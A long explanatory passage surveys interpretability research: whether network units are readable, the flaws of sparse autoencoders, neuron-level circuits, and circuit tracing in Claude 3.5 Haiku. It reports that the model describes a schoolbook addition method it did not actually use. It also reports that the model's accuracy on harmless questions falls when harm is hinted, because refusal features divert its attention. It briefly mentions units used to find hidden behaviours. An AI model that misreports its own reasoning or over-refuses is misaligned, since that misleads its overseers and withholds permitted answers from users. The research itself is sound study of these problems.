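According to Gao Yunyi, Cammarata blames the mistake on feature visualisation. The program that draws the image uses anything that raises the unit's activation, and ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the drawings picked up whiskers and fur. This made units look like animal detectors. Cammarata's team changed the method to keep the drawings closer to how real photographs activate the unit. They found the round shapes by looking at what suppresses each unit as well as what activates it.

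The second correction concerns the units that *Zoom In* described as dog detectors. Gao Yunyi reports that Cammarata's team traced and ablated the connections and concluded that these units detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Many dogs and cars in ImageNet fit that description. On this reading, a connection from a car detector to these units is unsurprising, because these units detect that the car faces forwards, and later units use this information to identify both cars and dogs.

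In the toy model, Wᵀ reads each feature back out of the shared units. Cammarata also points out that if "car" were hidden among InceptionV1's dog units, some later unit should read the combination that stands for "car", but "nothing reads that combination". He adds that the car circuit was the only one of its kind the researchers ever showed, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

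Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. During training, a unit's meaning branches, and those branches then branch again. In an example that Gao Yunyi describes, a unit first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends to other yellow things, to round things and to creatures found in fields of flowers, and eventually to dogs in those fields and to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination arbitrary, although each step was small. Cammarata says he has watched units in image models grow this way, and reports the same pattern in language models.

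A network in superposition could have grouped its features in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher learns almost nothing about cats or cars from finding that they share a unit. If a unit instead comes to respond to more things by generalising, the grouping reflects something the network has learned about how its inputs are related.

Cammarata supports the hypothesis with evidence from new networks. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the units easy to interpret at every size. The smaller networks had broader units, such as one for cars of every kind, while the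 larger ones had several units that each covered part of such a category.

Gao Yunyi reports that he also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten units were clear but broad, though they should have been unreadable if networks that run out of units combine unrelated features. One responded to curves and loops, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to different kinds of round shape.

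### What the new evidence supports

Cammarata makes a historical claim, that the classic examples in InceptionV1 were not superposition, and a general claim that the units of a network are the right parts to study. These claims need different evidence.

The explainer reported that no property shared by cats and cars had been found, while Cammarata's team reports responses to foxes, flames and water jets. The historical claim is easy to test because the network and its weights are public, so anyone can show the unit new photographs. If the V-shape account is right, V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars should activate the unit about as strongly as a cat's face does. Cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V shape should activate it much less. The account also has to explain the cat legs in the older visualisations.

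The apparent lack of a later unit that separates the combined features is a stronger argument against superposition than the new names for the units, because superposition requires such a unit and the weights show which later units could do this. But the argument concerns a single circuit. If that circuit was not an example of superposition, it is no longer evidence for it, though other examples might still exist elsewhere in the network.

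*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Some of these entries behaved like curve detectors and filled gaps in the set that researchers had found among the individual units. The autoencoder also split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. Superposition would explain both results, since it predicts features that no single unit represents.

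Cammarata reads such results differently. According to Gao Yunyi, his team found that the features produced by sparse autoencoders respond to a range of inputs several times broader than the original units do. The article raises the possibility that the autoencoder creates these features. This worry is reasonable because the method always produces a dictionary, whether or not the network uses it. For the missing curve detectors, researchers could run the same test that the car circuit failed, checking whether later layers use those directions and whether changing them alters the network's output about curves.

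The experiment with ten units shows that a network short of space can merge related features instead of packing unrelated ones together, which the toy model cannot do when its features are independent. But detectors for curves at different angles are easy to merge because they are so closely related. Near the end of a classifier, where the features include teapots, ambulances and spaniels, fewer features may be similar enough to merge. Cammarata's smaller networks are better evidence on this point, because he reports that they remained readable throughout.

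Evidence from another classifier counts directly against the general claim. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the units of AlexNet with its principal components. A principal component is a weighted combination of units. The first is the combination that varies most from image to image, and each later one captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Dey and colleagues found that a few components account for much of the variation in AlexNet's activations and strongly affect what the network does. In a study with human participants, the most important components were also significantly easier to interpret than the most important units.

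These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who also studied AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found that units are more specialised than random mixtures of units, and Dey and colleagues found that a well-chosen mixture is better still. The results aren't evidence for superposition. Principal components are perpendicular to one another, so a layer can't have more of them than it has units. The AlexNet result resembles the two-unit example, in which "cat" and "car" were both spread across the units without saving any space.

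They do count against the idea that units are always the most readable parts. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet dates from 2012 and has the kind of old architecture he blames for unreadable layers. Zhou and colleagues provide some independent support for the view that design and training affect readability. They trained AlexNet with dropout in one of its later layers, which means that random units in that layer were switched off during training. This spread the information about each class over many units and greatly reduced the number of interpretable ones. But if readability depends on such choices, the 99% figure describes the networks Cammarata built, and other networks need to be checked one by one. He says that retraining the original InceptionV1 architecture still gives messy deep layers, although he found that even the least readable units there had extended their responses to neighbouring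 concepts.

### Who decides what is readable

Each of these results depends on someone's judgement of what counts as interpretable. Zhou and colleagues scored a unit by how well the image regions that activate it overlap with regions that people had labelled as showing one of 1,198 concepts. This standard is public and repeatable, but it only covers concepts on the list. A detector for V shapes would score badly if nobody had labelled the V shapes. Dey and colleagues instead relied on participants in a user study, who did not need a list of concepts in advance.

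The figure of 99% to 100% comes from Cammarata's own work on networks he trained to test his idea. Discussing a similar estimate for language models, he explains that the share of units with one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what the researcher regards as "one thing". He thinks why things share a unit matters more than any single score, and he included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

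His hypothesis makes this problem harder. If a unit's meaning may spread from rapeseed to broccoli through a series of small steps, a patient researcher could find a path between almost any two things. Watching the unit during training helps, because the steps should appear in the order the explanation proposes. Repeating the training from different random weights would also help, because groupings that reflect real relationships should recur more often than arbitrary ones.

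Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay, Gao Yunyi reports, but the field has not settled on its view. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still treats individual units as often polysemantic and favours looking for features in a layer as a whole. *Calibrated concept profiles*, published the same month, takes no side between units and learned features. It notes that lists of readable units have come without a stated threshold and that readings have not carried over from one study to the next. It proposes treating the reading of a unit as a measurement, with the image set, unit of measurement and resolution all stated, so that researchers could repeat it on another network and compare the results.

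Even a unit that is easy to interpret may do something other than its name suggests, like the microprocessor's brightness-tuned transistors. Researchers can predict from a name such as "V shape" when a unit will be active, but to learn what the network uses it for, they still have to follow its connections and change its activation. Ablating the bed unit confirmed that the network uses it to recognise bedrooms, but removing it harmed recognition of youth hostels more, which nobody would have guessed from the name alone.

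## Language models and the search for the right parts

A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Attention layers carry information between positions, and layers of hidden units work on one position at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 4,096 numbers in its stream and about 460,000 hidden units.

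Explaining such a model requires first choosing which of its parts to describe. The individual numbers in the stream are a poor choice, because someone could mix them all together, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves the same. Hidden units are a more natural choice, since the model applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. But many units in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things, as some had in image classifiers. By 2023, many researchers had stopped trying to interpret units directly and were training a second network to find better parts, though several groups returned to the units in 2026.

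### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model uses superposition, its activations at any moment are the sum of a few features from a much larger set, each with its own direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that set. It takes a list of activations x, for example the residual stream at one layer, and its encoder estimates how strongly each entry in a dictionary is present:

f = ReLU(W_enc·(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

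The decoder then adds up the directions of the entries in those amounts:

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_pre

There is one number in f for each dictionary entry, and usually many more entries than numbers in x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the weights and the biases b to lower this loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

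The toy model with three features in two units shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0) and f = (2, 1, 1) both reconstruct the activations (1, 0) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

The penalty also has two side effects. Lowering f1 from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the autoencoder tends to understate how strong a feature is. The penalty can also favor extra entries if features 1 and 2 often appear together. Their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Using both entries incurs a penalty of 0.2, while using a single extra entry for the combination incurs 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss by using spare dictionary entries for common combinations,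 even if the model doesn't treat those combinations as features.

After training, a person or another language model names each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic did this for a one-layer language model with 512 hidden units. Their dictionary of 4,096 entries included one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Rated from 0 to 14 on how clear and consistent its meaning was, the median entry scored 12, while the median hidden unit scored 0.

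In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that changing an entry could change the model's behaviour in the way the entry's label suggested.

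### What went wrong with the dictionaries

Researchers can test how much an autoencoder misses by replacing the real activations x with the reconstruction x̂ and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock algorithm, agreed but warned that converting a loss into computing power is difficult. A circuit made of dictionary entries needs autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

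Repeating the training also gives different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that about 30% of the entries were shared. This is the identifiability problem of the tiny logic networks on a larger scale, because two dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well while dividing them into different parts.

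Leask and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the directions in another's dictionary to test whether the entries were basic parts, and found that many were not. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". One would expect this if the sparsity penalty favors entries for common combinations. The researchers also found that small dictionaries missed information that larger ones contained, so no particular size gave a complete list of basic parts.

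Autoencoders can also produce sensible-looking entries for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated test rated the entries about as interpretable as those from trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this result and others like it to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance.

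A model with random weights still produces different activations for different words. An entry that responds to one word can therefore have an accurate name without reflecting anything the model learned. Entries from trained models can still be meaningful, but a list of matching texts is not enough evidence that an entry is part of a learned computation.

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported testing whether dictionaries were useful in practice by using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of activations with weights learned from labelled examples, did this almost perfectly, even for kinds of request that were not in its training data. Detectors built from a small number of dictionary entries did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A dictionary could still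 identify a model's parts correctly and make a poor detector, but the result removed one of the practical reasons for accepting its errors.

### Circuits made of ordinary units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier studies had put units at a disadvantage by comparing dictionary entries with a hidden layer's output, which already mixes the layer's units together. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the units themselves.

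They tested Llama 3.1 8B on grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The strength of its preference, m, is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. To estimate a unit's importance, they compared the sentence with a version in which the subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse:

importance = (change in the unit's activation) × (gradient of m with respect to that activation)

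They kept the units with the highest estimates as the circuit and ablated the rest by holding them at their average activations. They then calculated how much of the preference was left:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m for the whole model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 5 points above the incorrect one, the circuit alone scores it 4.6 points above, and the model with everything ablated scores it 1 point above. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the circuit is complete, this should shrink the gap as much as ablating everything does. This test can reveal backups like those in the four-unit logic network.

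About 200 units, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made from layer outputs had to be about 100 times as large. With an older method of estimating importance, circuits made from units still had to be somewhat larger than those made from dictionary entries. A newer method removed this difference by treating each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for the given sentence. The researchers used this simplification only to choose the units and tested the circuits in the original model.

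Single units could also affect answers to factual questions. Arora and colleagues asked a related model 50 questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. One unit's automatically written description was about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most questions by changing only this unit's activation.

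Other evidence favours learned features. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues report that dictionary entries influence the facts a model produces more than units do, are easier to interpret, and distinguish better between related and unrelated facts. The grammar result shows that researchers should include units in the comparison, but given this evidence it doesn't show that units are the best parts for every purpose. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits had mostly left units out.

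Some learned features still match individual units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a hidden layer's output from its input. They counted a transcoder feature as matching a unit if its input and output weights each had a directional similarity above 0.7 to the unit's, where 1 means identical directions.

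In 13 public transcoders, such matches made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting weights. This suggests the stable part of a transcoder is often a copy of what was already in the model. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also think models use some structure that single units don't capture, and they call for better ways to find it.

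### Whether a unit has one job

The units in recent models are slightly more complicated than those in the exclusive-or network. Each computes two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, g and u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so g works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation a can be strongly positive or negative, depending on u. The unit then adds a times a fixed direction to the stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream the opposite way. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a unit its poles and often describe them separately.

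In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata extended his argument about image classifiers to language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

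Cammarata's estimate allows for recursive generalization, the gradual branching he also describes in image classifiers. One unit first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He regards this as one job that grew. Another unit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, so counting its weak activations would add related topics to its job.

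In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the hidden units form many small groups called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, while one shared expert works on every token.

They first tested how many activations matter. At each layer and for each token, they ranked the 4,096 units in the chosen experts by activation strength and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, leaving 320. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they consider modest. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small percentage rise in a good model's loss can correspond to a considerable amount of training. Still, most of what these units contribute evidently comes from their strongest activations.

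Next, they traced what makes each unit active and which later units use its output, and sorted these patterns into "modes". Most units had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A unit for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are polysemantic, but found that these had few enough modes to describe. This fits with *NeuronScope* (2026), which treats many units in language models as polysemantic and describes them more accurately by splitting each unit's activity into several meanings.

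Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on units and write short descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

- A second model used a description to judge whether the unit would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the unit's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the unit, measured against the most that such a replacement could have repaired.
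- A model used the description to write new texts. Some made the unit more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first of these tests is fairly easy to pass. If a unit responds to all the western states of the US, the description "mentions of Colorado" could still do well against random text, because few random passages mention any of those states. A vague description is less likely to pass the second test, because the prediction has to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. Writing a new text to activate the unit tests the description on unseen inputs. But these tests mostly concern strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found both the largest effects and the most accurate descriptions.

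Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what a unit adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and to questions about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. In both cases, the unit adds "John". An existing automated description of when the unit is active didn't mention the name.

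In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not mean that 99% of units have only one meaning, since a unit could contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another. The finding is still useful for explaining a single answer, because the surrounding text usually shows which meaning applies.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other common objections to using units. The first is that different layers might represent the same concept in different ways. When they moved the outputs of units to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection is that facts are spread over many units. They did usually have to change many units to make the model get a fact wrong, but those units generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of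 them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried units on practical tasks, as Google DeepMind had done with dictionary entries. They report that the units they selected detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness that dictionary entries share on this kind of task. Units did better at changing what a model does, working about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Units also require no second network, so they have no reconstruction error.

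### How many units the model needs at once

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ran the test in reverse on 23 open models, fixing the acceptable rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many units each model had to keep for each token.

The share of units fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number it needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happened in the other families of models without experts:

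| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading the descriptions of those 286,000 units at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break, and would cover only one token. This rules out explaining all of a large model's behaviour by reading the active units one at a time. It doesn't show that the units are hard to interpret, since a larger model may just have units that are more specific. And as the grammar circuits show, a person doesn't need every unit to explain one particular aspect of an answer.

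In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how representative the original test was. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and including it raises the share of active units the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active units together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make units look more selective than they are, because a unit in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. The post reports that in two other mixture-of-experts models, units looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, instead of the router, sorted the same tokens into groups. This check had not been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the post notes that this model's router depends much less on which token it is given.

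### Readable units with a crowded stream between them

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream but not in its MLP hidden units, at least in a well-trained model that is using most of its capacity. Arguments about superposition often treat all of a model's activations alike.

One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 units write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, which has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, so most of the units' output directions must overlap with others. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that having to correct the resulting errors would probably hurt a model more than the superposition helped it.

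Interference can build up even when each overlap is small. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64. But if 10,000 units with random directions were active at a strength of 1, their overlaps with any one direction would typically add up to about √10,000/64, or 1.6, which is more than the strength of a single real signal. Training can arrange the directions better than chance would, and a unit can ignore weak input, but both methods have limits.

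Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separate components. With this method, the hidden layers had fewer active components than units, whereas superposition among the units would suggest more. Her view would reconcile much of the evidence on both sides, because Tigges and colleagues studied hidden units, while researchers have often trained sparse autoencoders on the stream. The units could be readable even if the stream is not.

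A crowded stream makes it harder to work out how units affect one another. To estimate the connection between two units in different layers, a researcher can measure how much the direction the first writes to overlaps with the direction the second reads from. But because so many directions share the stream, the directions of two unrelated units may also overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

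Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model to study these weights. They broke its calculation into direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, then scored each connection by how much it changed the output and whether the change helped. In earlier work on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Even with a perfect description of every feature, someone who read those weights as lines of a program would see steps that the model never carries out.

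### What a description leaves out

Cammarata's essay attracted attention outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the chief executive of OpenAI was particularly interested in it during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. MIT Technology Review reported on the reaction on October 19, 2026, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises its article. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly.

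Potts commented three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. The claim that most units have a short description is now much better supported than a hunch, although the strongest evidence comes from a few open models and partly from the company that made the claim. His other point, that the underlying problems are no easier, is about what researchers can do with the descriptions.

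Jacob Hilton of ARC made a similar objection. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the poles with one main job, while ARC wants an explanation that accounts for what a network does. By that standard, ARC had not fully explained even its own test network with 16 hidden units.

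*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself said some people had taken his claims too far, and that he still considered it an open question how much combinations of units matter. In the grammar experiment, about 200 units reproduced the model's choice of verb almost perfectly. But when Arora and colleagues tested the connections as well, starting from the 1,000 most important units, they needed about 100,000 connections to get just over 80% of the way to reproducing that choice. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

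Descriptions may also fail on unfamiliar texts, where people most need to predict what a model will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" might pass all of Goodfire's tests and still fail this one, because anyone can see that the prompt mentions Colorado.

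Researchers can sometimes work out what calculation a group of units performs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports 28 units in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that do addition. The model uses the same units for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The units fall into groups that respond to numbers at different periods, much like the frequencies in the small network that learned to add on a clock face. Describing one of these units as responding to every tenth number might be correct, but it would not reveal that the group adds. To discover that, researchers had to study the units together, and they already knew from smaller networks how a transformer can add with waves.

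## What can be traced inside a production language model

Even a good description of every unit doesn't show how the units combine to produce a particular answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study tasks such as arithmetic, rhyming and medical diagnosis. In both, the researchers traced learned features instead of single units.

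### Building a substitute

Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's hidden layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer. Its activation there is:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one, so the estimated output of hidden layer ℓ is a sum over all the layers up to that point:

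ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ·a_1 + W_2→ℓ·a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real output, plus a penalty for each active feature:

penalty = λ · tanh(c · |W| · a)

|W| is the combined length of all the feature's output weights, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty mainly limits how many features are active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Typically around a hundred are active at each token.

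If the transcoder were perfect, researchers could replace all the hidden layers with it and study the result. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this in an 18-layer test model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They made the test harder by excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, but the gap is still large. Errors in one layer also change the input to the next.

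They therefore made a corrected substitute for each prompt they wanted to explain. If a number in a hidden layer's real output was 10 and the transcoder gave 8, they added a fixed correction of 2, which they called an error node. They also kept the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, at the values the original model used for that prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this "local" replacement model from the "full" one without corrections.

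The local version gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. The corrections would guarantee this even if the transcoder were useless, so the matching output is not evidence that the transcoder found the right mechanism.

### From a prompt to a graph

With attention and the other nonlinear steps between features fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is:

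influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (connection from s to t)

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. If a feature for capitals contributes 1.5 and the error nodes contribute 0.3, the total is 3, and the "Austin" feature activates if that exceeds its threshold. Researchers can interpret the 2.7 from the two features, but not the 0.3 from the error nodes.

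An attribution graph shows all these influences for one prompt, from its tokens through the features to the output. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of connections. An automatic procedure keeps only the most influential parts, and the resulting graph usually has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand, which reduces the graph to a handful of labelled boxes in the published diagram.

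Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin works alongside this chain.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it against the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

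The last experiment matters most, because a graph can contain the wrong number of steps. Suppose one layer works out an intermediate result and a later layer uses it. A single cross-layer feature that responds to the right prompts can produce both layers' outputs. Once the penalty has levelled off, it is about 2λ for two strong features and about λ for one, so training can favour a single feature even though the model takes two steps. The change from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence that the original model uses the intermediate state.

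In these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues hold the early layers at their altered values, so some of the effects on features in those layers have to agree with the graph and are weaker evidence for it. They give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. They also settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

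People who add 36 and 59 on paper usually add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku works along two paths at once:

| Path | What its features combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone. But numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it. For example, an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85.

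To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation for each sum. Some features respond to narrow ranges of numbers and others to particular last digits. The crucial step uses features that work like entries in a memorised addition table. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order.

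The last-digit path performs addition modulo 10, but here it is only part of a larger calculation. The graph labels the entries in the table but does not show how the transcoder's features arise from the model's own weights.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6-and-9 feature active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. In a list of citations, it helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model evidently got 1995 by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does.

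The model can also use a sum without stating it. When it is given (4 + 5) × 3, some of its features promote "9" as an answer, but others detect that the calculation is unfinished and use the 9 as an intermediate value to compute 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, including the carried 1. They traced the answer it gave just before this explanation and found the same parallel paths as in the shorter prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. Training did not require the explanation to match the calculation, so a model can fluently describe a correct method that it did not use.

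### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful examples, and they write that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The interventions support the accounts of individual examples, but they can't show that the model processes the prompts where the method failed in a similar way. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the papers, says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

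Error nodes are one reason a trace can be incomplete. They have a measurable influence on later features but no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one stops there. Including them is more honest than leaving them out because they give a sense of how much is missing, but it doesn't reduce the missing part.

An attribution graph can show information moving from one position to another, but it can't show why the model's attention moved it. For some prompts, this is the main thing to explain. Lindsey and colleagues describe one such case, in which the model gives the opposite of "small" in French. The features for opposites affect the answer largely by changing where the model attends, and the graph can't include this step.

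Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined attention directly in the same model. They gave it 129 two-choice questions that it normally answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Features for harm and refusal interacted to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Researchers can evidently study attention with similar tools, but they had to design a separate analysis to do so.

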